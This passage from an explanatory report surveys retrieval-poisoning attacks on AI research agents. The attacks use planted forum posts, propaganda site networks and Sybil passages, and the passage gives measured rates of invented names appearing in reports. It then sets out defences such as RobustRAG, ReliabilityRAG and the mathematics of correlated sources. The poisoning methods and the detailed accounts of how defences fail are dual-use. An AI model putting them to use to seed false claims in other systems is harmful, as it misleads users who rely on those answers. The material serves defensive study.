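| Report mentioned it, when the search returned the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's headline rate of 38% to 51% comes from the last row. Across all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%. The planted words typically made up only 0.1% to 3.1% of the text the searches returned, depending on the system.

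Placing the text across a whole forum or section of a site raised the overall rate to 41% for Co-STORM and 51% for STORM, but did not raise it for OmniThink. In another test, the agents read complete Reddit threads, and up to three pages per topic ended with a longer planted text. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports.

The results also varied by topic. When the search returned the planted text, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treated an unknown currency as less credible. These rates are based on small numbers of questions. For weight-loss supplements, no search returned the planted text, because the systems rarely retrieved the same public forum page twice. The researchers suggest that health authorities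 and similar sites dominate those results.

### What a mention is worth

The study measured mentions, which can range from passing remarks to firm recommendations, but did not measure confidence. One report called an invented Mexican restaurant "highly recommended" and cited a single Reddit page. Another described the invented cryptocurrency more cautiously, as one of several "emerging" options.

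The number of citations did not reliably show how many sources supported a claim. In one example, OmniThink generated praise for the invented restaurant and cited two real restaurants' websites, neither of which could have mentioned it. A user would have seen two apparent sources for a claim that came only from planted text.

The researchers later ran a larger test on medical supplements, after forum moderators said companies were already trying to manipulate AI answers about these products. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts. The search returned the planted text for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named a compound that did not exist. In the published example, the report said that "some" users had switched to the compound, although only one planted comment said so.

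These results do not show how often the attack would work on a commercial product. The researchers could not alter what OpenAI's and Google's research agents retrieved, and they considered it unethical to post false text publicly, so they only examined which pages those agents cited. Public posting sites made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent therefore looks less exposed, though it may have read such pages without citing them.

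Excluding every site where anyone can post would stop this attack. When the researchers did this with Co-STORM, the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people search Reddit.

Less drastic defences failed. Filters for unnatural text had caught some of the earlier blocker documents, but here they would have removed real users' writing instead of the planted text, which was more fluent. Comparing reports didn't expose the attack either, because an attacked report resembled its own clean version more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other.

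### Promotional posts on real forums

Complaints from Reddit moderators are evidence that companies are trying something similar. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of the biohackers forum said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were flooding it with posts for chatbots to collect. The forum banned discussion of peptides as a result.

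A moderator told 404 Media about a post in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, included screenshots from an app, and added a link to the app once other people had replied. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. If so, the post was covert advertising, but the example does not show whether it changed any AI answer, how confident such an answer was, or how many sources supported it.

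Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. Verification could make it harder for one party to pose as many users, but it would not stop a real person from posting one misleading comment, which was enough in the main experiment.

### Networks of sites that publish for chatbots

Governments and their supporters can publish on a much larger scale than a supplement company. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles across its roughly 150 websites in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read them, which is one reason to suspect that the articles are meant for machines. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a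 day.

The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A claim that appears on thirty of them may therefore come from a single original report. In controlled tests, models often treated such copies as confirmation.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a group that monitors misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots included older versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, with ChatGPT-4o among them. They repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

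A second study found much less. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. At least three-eighths of the responses that referred to those sites therefore did not repeat the false claims, and a chatbot can cite a site to correct it.

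The two studies addressed different questions. NewsGuard chose stories because the network had spread them, so its 33% figure measures how chatbots handle the network's own material. Alyukov and colleagues started from a broader set of Kremlin narratives, and they attribute the references they found mainly to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. When a search finds almost nothing else about a story, a chatbot can take its answer from even a weak source.

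Invented numbers show how large a difference the choice of questions can make. Suppose that chatbots repeat a false claim 40% of the time when the topic is a data void and 1% of the time otherwise. If 10% of the questions concern data voids, the overall rate is:

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 4.9%

If 80% of them do, the same chatbots have a rate of 32.2%. Both published rates could therefore be accurate, but neither measures how often a typical user would encounter the network's claims. Changes to the chatbots between the two studies may also explain part of the gap. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney later tried two of NewsGuard's stories, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false, though UTS (2025) presents this as an anecdote.

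Laboratory results support the data-void explanation. As noted earlier, poisoning attacks became much less successful when researchers added more correct documents to a collection. The explanation is also consistent with the results for the weight-loss questions, where the planted comments never reached the agents.

But a data void does not rule out deliberate manipulation, since someone can look for a gap and fill it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Lawfare describes a less direct route: false stories spread through so many fringe outlets that they reach AI answers, whether or not anyone intended them to. Alyukov and colleagues call their study small, so it is better evidence that the network had little influence on average than that it had none on obscure topics.

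These rates also count claims rather than confidence, and they do not reveal how many of the network's sites stood behind each answer.

Planted content has been linked to Israel as well as Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, published in October 2026, describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, none with a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The apparent aim was to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. The article doesn't report any measurement of whether this worked.

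### False claims that an agent saves

Many agents save notes to a memory and read them again in later tasks, so a false claim can persist after the search that found it. Suppose the booking agent finds a scammer's number and saves it as the airline's contact number. A month later, it reads the note instead of searching. The original post may be gone by then, and if the note doesn't record its source, the agent cannot tell that the number came from an anonymous post. If the agent does search and finds another copy of the number, it may count its own note as a second source.

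Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a short-lived version of this. Co-STORM stores cited material while it works and draws on that store when it writes the report. Planted text that one part of the system cited in a single turn could therefore end up in the report. In the main test, every planted excerpt that the search returned entered the store, and about half of the runs where this happened produced a report that mentioned the invented name.

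That demonstration took place within one task. The phone number scams are observed attacks, but they are evidence that false claims appear in new answers, not that an agent saved and reused those claims.

Memory could still turn a modest risk into a lasting one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of picking up a false recommendation in each task, the rate at which Co-STORM named the invented supplement, and saves every recommendation permanently. If the tasks are independent, the chance that its memory contains at least one false recommendation after ten tasks is:

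1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

In practice, tasks on the same topic would often use the same pages, so the risk would be concentrated in some agents' memories.

False claims can also persist in a model's training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says that material from the Pravda network has entered the training data of major chatbots, while NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza, describes data that chatbots retrieve. Repetition alone does not show whether a chatbot got a claim from training or retrieval. The difference matters because users can inspect a cited page but cannot trace a claim that the model absorbed in training, and developers can block a website from search results much more easily than they can remove what a model has learned from it.

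An agent's saved notes are easier to correct than its training. The agent can record where and when it found each claim, and check the source again before taking any high-stakes action.

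## Tolerating a limited number of corrupted sources: Byzantine aggregation and RobustRAG

An agent often cannot tell which of its sources are corrupted, but it may still be able to combine them so that a few corrupted ones cannot change the result, whatever they contain. This works only if the number of corrupted sources stays below some limit. Engineers have long used this approach with faulty computers and sensors, and since 2024 researchers have adapted it to retrieved documents.

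A Byzantine source may report anything, including lies chosen to do the most harm. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In their story, generals camped around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some may be traitors. The generals stand for computers that must act on the same information even if some malfunction.

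### Generals and traitors

One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a loyal lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, because the messages are the same in both cases. If loyal lieutenants always obey the commander, a lying colleague can't mislead them, but a treacherous commander can order one to attack and the other to retreat.

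Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant is a traitor, at least two of the three versions each loyal lieutenant has are true. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and see the same three versions, so they decide the same way. In general, agreement requires that fewer than a third of the machines be traitors. Signed messages remove this limit, because a traitor can no longer misquote anyone.

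An agent reading web pages has an easier task than machines that must agree with one another, because it reads each page directly and doesn't have to reach the same conclusion as other readers. It therefore needs only a majority of its sources to be uncorrupted. With five sources, it can tolerate two corrupted ones, whereas five machines exchanging unsigned messages can tolerate only one faulty machine.

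### One lie in a mean and in a median

Suppose five sources estimate a quantity at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. An attacker corrupts them one at a time, starting with the lowest, and makes each report 1,000.

| Corrupted sources | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 210 | 13 |
| 2 | 407.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 605.4 | 1,000 |

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. A single false value can do this to a mean, however many honest sources there are. A median can't be pushed arbitrarily far until half the data are bad, which is why lenders use medians to combine price feeds.

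Even below that point, corrupted sources can shift the median. Two of them moved it from 12 to 14, the highest honest estimate, which is enough to trigger an agent that acts on anything above 13.5.

### Sensors that report a range

Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) gives a method for combining sources that report their uncertainty. Each sensor gives an interval, which contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, the method finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals. The fused interval runs from the lowest of these points to the highest.

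For example, four sensors, at most one of them faulty, might report [10, 12], [11, 13], [11.5, 12.5] and [14, 15]. The fused interval is [11.5, 12], the only range that three of the intervals share, so the fourth sensor has no effect.

Now suppose the fourth sensor reports [12.2, 14] instead. Between 12.2 and 12.5 it overlaps with two of the uncorrupted sensors, so three intervals cover that stretch too. The fused interval still contains the true value, but it grows to [11.5, 12.5], twice its previous width. A corrupted sensor can therefore add false uncertainty even when the method tolerates it. For example, a machine that must shut down if the value could exceed 12.3 would now do so needlessly.

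Any point that three sensors cover must lie within the intervals of at least two working sensors, so no report from the fourth sensor could stretch the result beyond [11, 12.5]. Marzullo proved more generally that if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the fused interval is no wider than the widest interval from a working sensor. If half or more may be faulty, the fused interval can be arbitrarily wide.

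Radoslav Ivanov, Miroslav Pajic and Insup Lee studied an attacker who tries to widen the fused interval without being detected in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (2014). The attacker does the most damage after seeing the other sensors' readings, so they recommended that the most precise sensors transmit first. An agent on the web cannot control the order in this way, because anyone planting a false page can read the honest ones before writing it.

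### RobustRAG, step by step

Documents are harder to combine than numbers because they have no natural order and can give the same answer in different words. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence to guarantee a minimum quality for free-form answers when some retrieved passages are corrupt. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and can write anything in a fixed number of passages.

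RobustRAG splits the passages into groups, usually of one passage each, and the model answers the question from each group separately. A false passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer. RobustRAG also discards any answer of "I don't know" and uses the rest, which should weaken documents that make a system hedge or refuse.

The system then combines the answers in one of two ways. In keyword aggregation, it counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. Each answer counts only once per keyword, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within one passage. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer. The model then answers the question again using the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

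The other way, decoding aggregation, works as the model writes. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the token with the highest total leads the next one by a large enough margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one corrupted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

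The last step, certification, happens during testing and uses questions with known answers. It works out every response an attacker could cause and records the worst. Suppose the question is which mountain is highest, and one of ten passages is corrupt. Among the nine honest answers, six mention Everest, one mentions Nepal and none mentions Fuji. A keyword is kept if at least two answers mention it. The attacker can add one mention of any keyword, which is enough to include Nepal but not Fuji, and cannot remove Everest. The model may therefore see "Everest" or "Everest, Nepal". If it answers correctly from both, no corrupted passage can make it wrong, and the question counts as certified.

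For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a simple vote. The answer is certified if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones.

### What the certificate covers

The table gives accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy with one of ten passages corrupted. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news.

| Questions | Aggregation | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
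|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | vote | 81%, 71% | 78%, 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | keywords | 71%, 38% | 64%, 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | decoding | 62%, 37% | 61%, 31% |
| Natural Questions | keywords | 61%, 26% | 56%, 31% |
| Natural Questions | decoding | 62%, 29% | 53%, 36% |

Without the defence, Llama-2-7B scored 79%, 61% and 57% on the three sets, so the defence lowered its accuracy only slightly. Both models are several generations old, and each set had only 100 questions.

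A certified accuracy of 38% means that for 38 questions in 100, no single corrupted passage could have produced a wrong answer. The other 62 are not necessarily vulnerable. When Xiang and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B with poisoned passages on the short-answer news questions, keyword aggregation kept accuracy at 72%, compared with 16% for the undefended system. Accuracy under a known attack can exceed the certified figure because certification covers every possible attack on a single passage, including those not yet invented.

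Certified accuracy falls as the number of corrupted passages rises, and reaches zero at five out of ten. Putting three passages in each group restored the accuracy Mistral-7B had lost with decoding aggregation, but weakened the guarantee. Ten passages then make only four groups, so one corrupted passage can spoil a quarter of the answers.

The certificate covers accuracy on test questions, not confidence in a particular answer. An agent could roughly gauge that confidence from the votes. If at most f sources are corrupt, it could act only when one answer leads by more than f votes, because that answer must also lead among the honest sources.

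Corrupt sources can still make the agent ask a person when it doesn't need to. Suppose the booking agent allows for two corrupt sources out of ten. Of the eight honest sources, six list the fare as refundable and two list it as non-refundable. If both corrupt sources also list it as non-refundable, the count becomes six to four. The lead is no longer more than two, so the agent asks a person, even though the honest sources favoured one answer by three to one.

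### Weighting sources by reliability

RobustRAG gives every passage an equal say. Later defences try to give better sources more influence, but they need some way to identify them.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has a model answer from each document separately. A second model marks pairs of answers that contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents rank higher in the search results. The first model then reads the chosen documents together, so it loses less information than it would with keywords.

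The researchers proved that if there are enough documents and at most a fifth of them are corrupt, the chosen set very probably contains no corrupt ones. The proof assumes that the contradiction checker rarely errs. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half of the documents are corrupt.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with ten documents and GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The attack was a prompt injection in one document, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

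| Defence | No attack | Top result corrupted | Tenth result corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG gave up almost no accuracy when nobody attacked. It did better when the corrupt document ranked last, as its design intends.

The two groups disagree about whether to trust a page's rank. Shen and colleagues argue that a false page is unlikely to reach the top because developers have spent more than two decades making search engines resistant to manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can influence it. How far rank can be trusted probably depends on the search system. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts took nearly all of the top five places, but those systems ranked texts only by similarity to the question, while commercial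 search engines also take into account who published a page.

Another approach is to estimate reliability from each source's record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, start by giving all sources equal weight and letting them vote on a set of test questions. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. The system converts these scores into weights, votes again and repeats until the weights settle. With N sources, a source with reliability w gets the weight:

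v = N × w − 1

In one example, six sources were asked when a television series returned. Two with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 answered November 2018, one with 0.89 answered November 2017, and three gave no answer. A plain vote chooses 2018. The formula gives the first two a combined weight of about 1.5 and the third a weight of about 4.3, so the weighted vote correctly chooses 2017.

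In a harsher test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Plain voting became much less accurate once more than four sources were the unreliable kind, while the weighted vote lost much less accuracy. But the weighted vote takes its first estimate from a plain vote, so if most of the sources always gave the same false answer, they would win that vote and appear the most reliable. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a trusted source can suddenly start spreading falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account. Its old weight would then give those falsehoods more influence.

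A simpler system can assign weights by type of source. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed weight, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a small test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%. Documents with false labels were harder to suppress.

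False labels are a problem for more elaborate scores too. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) bases 45% of a document's trust score on its provenance, 35% on its consistency with other documents and 20% on relevance. It drops any document that scores below 0.35. Any document labelled as coming from a trusted source gets at least 0.45, so the filter never removes it, even if the label is forged and the content is false.

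Even with honest labels, a scoring rule can let numbers outweigh quality. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence for long answers, gives a claim with n supporting sources log(1 + n) points and adds half of the website's trust rating, which runs from 0.20 to 0.90. Leaving aside a smaller term for search rank, the scores are:

- one source with the highest rating: log 2 + 0.45 ≈ 1.14
- two sources with the lowest rating: log 3 + 0.10 ≈ 1.20

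Two of the least trusted websites therefore outweigh one of the most trusted. The designers chose this so that trust ratings could not override agreement between websites. That makes sense if the two websites are independent, but not if one person runs both.

### Medians for documents

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to apply the median to text more directly in *RAGSentinel*. They use a small model to represent each document's effect on the question as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. They find the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents, and discard documents that lie far from it. Using a mean instead let more attacks succeed and weakened the defense more than any other design change they tested.

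With one poisoned document among ten, the attack succeeded in 3% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and question set. With two poisoned documents, the rate stayed below 14% for Mistral-7B. Once four or more were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Four out of ten is still a minority, so the defence failed below its theoretical limit.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for the centre of a majority of passage combinations instead of a majority of passages. They report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one question set with 20% of the passages poisoned. Their guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poison, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the passages to be. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough. If three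 are poisoned, only 21 pairs are clean, so the guarantee no longer holds even though seven of the ten passages are clean.

### When the false passages are not a minority

All these guarantees concern the passages the model reads, and a few planted texts can make up most of those passages even when the collection is huge.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* by planting three passages per question. At least one reached the top five for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%. The planted passages skipped the first stage of the search, which favoured the attacker. When they had to pass through it, the figures fell to 76.6% and 19.9%.

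The researchers then tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG with short answers, where both methods reduce to the same vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the defences lowered the attack's success rate on questions where at least one planted passage got through only from 57.6% to 51.2%. They also cut accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

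The average does not show how sharply the results change as more planted passages get through. The comparison with the undefended rates below is approximate because those rates come from a separate test that kept the question and honest passages fixed.

| Planted passages among the five | No defence | Voting defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 23% |
| 2 | 54% | 52% |
| 3 | 58% | 59% |

The defences halved the attack's success rate when one passage was planted but barely helped when two were, even though three of the five passages were still honest. An honest passage helps only if it contains the answer. If one of the three gives the right answer and the others say nothing useful, two planted passages that give the same wrong answer win the vote. Xiang and colleagues had stated the condition that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones. An agent cannot easily know how many of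 its passages are both useful and honest.

Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, instead looks for a group of passages that closely resemble one another and the question, and removes it. This lowered the attack's success rate to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because uncorrupted passages about the same fact also resemble one another. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time.

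RAGSentinel removes passages that differ from the rest, which suits a few false passages among many honest ones. CoordGuard removes passages that cluster together, so it is better suited to a coordinated group of false ones. A defender therefore has to guess how many passages the attacker controls before choosing a method, and the wrong choice can remove the honest evidence.

### Questions that need more than one passage

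Processing passages separately limits the damage from a false one, but it also stops the model from combining information across passages. If one page names a film's director and another gives that person's birthplace, the model can't tell from either page alone where the film's director was born.

Quan and colleagues' results suggest that RobustRAG works less well when a question requires several passages. They tested it with three models on Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, and on HotpotQA, which was built around questions that combine facts from several passages. Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions and by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA. It also gave less protection on HotpotQA, where one PoisonedRAG document among ten succeeded 23% to 34% of the time, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions.

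Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. This could work for the film question, but an early mistake would carry over, since naming the wrong director would lead to the wrong birthplace even if every later source were honest.

Isolation might help here, because a model that read each post separately could not have made the false connections that misled the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments, though it would also have missed any valid ones.

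### Who counts as one source

Byzantine methods allow corrupt sources to cooperate, so they don't require sources to fail independently. But independence is often the reason for believing that most sources are honest. Suppose each of nine sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a vote among them is designed to survive four bad sources. The vote can fail if five or more are wrong together. If the sources fail independently, the chance of that is about 0.09%. If all nine take their information from one supplier that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 10%, and the vote gives no protection against the supplier's mistake.

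In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, so the attacker chooses the number of bad sources. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the attack its name, argued that a network can almost never rule it out unless a trusted authority checks identities. With ten honest sources, a plain vote tolerates nine liars, but an attacker who can publish under any number of names can exceed that limit. If ten more honest sources are consulted, the attacker only has to invent ten more names.

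Removing duplicate text does not solve this. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) consists of groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. The attacker can add passages but not alter existing ones. On average, two passages in a group share only about a third of their combined vocabulary, so a filter for near-copies would probably keep all six, and a vote would count them as six sources.

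To restore the limit, a system has to count something that an attacker cannot easily create. Some blockchains count computing power or money instead of accounts. An agent could count publishers instead of pages, which prevents one website from being counted twice but doesn't stop an attacker from registering ten websites. It could also consult only a fixed list of publishers. The attacker would then have to corrupt a majority of the organisations on the list, and the agent's designers could at least estimate how hard that is. However, as with excluding public forums, the agent would lose ordinary users' first-hand reports.

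## How much weight agreement between sources deserves

An agent comparing web pages usually cannot tell how many are corrupt. When several agree, it must decide how much the agreement should raise its confidence. In the booking example, three independent reports took the agent past its 80% threshold, while three copies left it no more confident than one report had. Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Two newspapers, for example, may interview different witnesses but rely on the same police statement. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers studied partly dependent evidence long before language models existed, and much of their work applies directly to agents.

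### Juries that share their evidence

Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that every juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the jurors' errors are independent. A majority then becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its probability of being right approaches one.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), argue that real groups never come close to this. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because they have still heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and sat in the same hot room. An analyst can restore independence by looking only at trials with the same circumstances, such as those with a lying witness who seems honest. But in some of those trials most jurors will be wrong,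 and a larger jury then makes a wrong majority more likely.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, separated two kinds of error. The evidence may point the wrong way, and a juror may misread it. Let q be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and M the probability that a majority reads it properly. Then:

P(majority is right) = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

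The second term covers juries that reach the right verdict by luck because they misread misleading evidence. Adding jurors raises M towards 1 but doesn't change q. The table assumes that each juror judges correctly 65% of the time and that shared evidence points to the truth 90% of the time.

| Jurors | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 62% |
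| 3 | 72% | 67% |
| 11 | 85% | 78% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Dietrich and List point out that if a conviction requires 95% confidence and the evidence can support only 90%, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify convicting.

When a language model answers ten times from the same search results, or a team of agents all read the same pages, the answers all depend on the same evidence. If the pages support the right answer 75% of the time and the agent starts from even odds, no number of runs can justify more than 75% confidence. A booking agent in this position should ask a person, even if all its runs agree.

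### When agreeing witnesses corroborate

Agreement can still be powerful evidence when sources are weak. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) starts from the common situation in which nobody has much reason to trust any single source and can judge the reports only by how well they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher C. I. Lewis had compared this to a trial, where testimonies that agree can lead to a verdict even if none of them would be enough alone.

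The weight that agreement between sources deserves depends partly on how likely they were to agree by chance. Suppose two independent sources each have the right answer 30% of the time and otherwise give a random one. On a yes-or-no question, each is right 65% of the time, and if they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.78. If the question is which of 1,000 phone numbers belongs to an airline, two matching answers are right with probability 0.995, because random answers would almost never match. But a scammer who posts one false number on two sites produces the same match. An agent that mistakes the two sites for independent sources is therefore misled most on questions where chance agreement is least likely.

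Two independent reports normally cannot provide support by agreeing if neither changes the odds alone, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so does the pair. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that such impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. An agent should apply this exception carefully, because copied reports also share incidental details.

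Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying than shared facts. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) notes that data integration, which merges records from many databases, has long had to deal with sources that copy one another. The field's methods infer the dependence between sources from their data and weight their votes accordingly. Suppose two databases are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. The table shows how likely each kind of match is.

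| Match | If independent | If one copied | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.64 | 0.80 | × 1.25 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.20 | × 50 |

This method needs a record of past answers that someone has checked, so it works for established databases but not for a website that a scammer registered last week.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, asked whether a second matching report is worth more from the same instrument or from another one. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it answers at random and gives a positive result with probability a. The second instrument is the better choice only if:

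2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1

Suppose an agent starts from even odds on a hypothesis. It gives each instrument a 20% chance of being fully reliable (r = 0.2) and assumes that an unreliable one answers at random, reporting positive 20% of the time (a = 0.2). One positive report raises the agent's confidence in the hypothesis to 69%. A second raises it to 84% if it comes from a different instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. An instrument answering at random would seldom report positive twice, so the repeat suggests that the instrument is reliable.

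This exception gives little support to repeated claims on the web. The model assumes that an unreliable instrument draws a new answer each time, but a web page shows the same text however often the agent opens it. A page written to promote a false claim would always make that claim, which corresponds to a = 1. In that case, a second report from the same page adds nothing, and a report from a different source is always better.

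Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable report can lower confidence. Suppose an agent is 50% confident that an airline has a generous refund policy. Each fare has a 30% chance of being refundable if the policy is generous and a 10% chance if it isn't. A comparison site has an even chance of being accurate, and otherwise labels 90% of fares refundable. If the site labels one fare refundable, the agent's confidence should rise to about 55%. If it labels a second fare refundable too, the agent's confidence should fall to about 52%, because the site is now more likely to be one that labels nearly every fare refundable.

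Even agreement between many sources can be suspicious. *Overwhelming evidence?* (University of Adelaide, 2016) describes research on why unanimous evidence can point to a failure of the whole system. One of its examples is an ancient Jewish law that barred conviction for a capital crime if every judge voted guilty. Even a small chance of a common fault can produce this effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something has made every source repeat a claim whether or not it is true, and that otherwise each source is right 90% of the time, independently of the rest.

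| Sources, all in agreement | Correct confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 60% |

If fifty independent sources each err 10% of the time, all of them will be right only about once in 200 cases, so a shared fault becomes a serious rival explanation when they all agree. *Too good to be true*, a post on a statistics blog, objects to a news report that confidence in unanimous witnesses eventually falls to the level of a random guess, and suggests that the result probably depends heavily on assuming independence. The calculation above does depend on that assumption. If honest websites would all repeat the same news agency story, their agreement is neither a sign of corruption nor much confirmation of the story.

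### The effective number of sources

A single formula covers the range between independent reports and copies. If k reports are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, they carry as much information as this many independent reports:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they are identical. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports.

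| Reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1 |

If the correlation between reports is ρ, the effective number of independent reports cannot exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many there are. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reports are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

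The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors and approximate for yes-or-no reports. For ten reports that the fare is refundable, each with reliability 0.65, it gives odds of 1.86 raised to the power 1.8, or about 3.1 to 1. The agent's confidence should therefore be about 76%, not the 99.8% it would get by treating the reports as independent. At this correlation, adding more pages could never take the agent past its 80% threshold, because together they would never count for more than two independent reports, which justify only 78% confidence.

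### Reports that add no information

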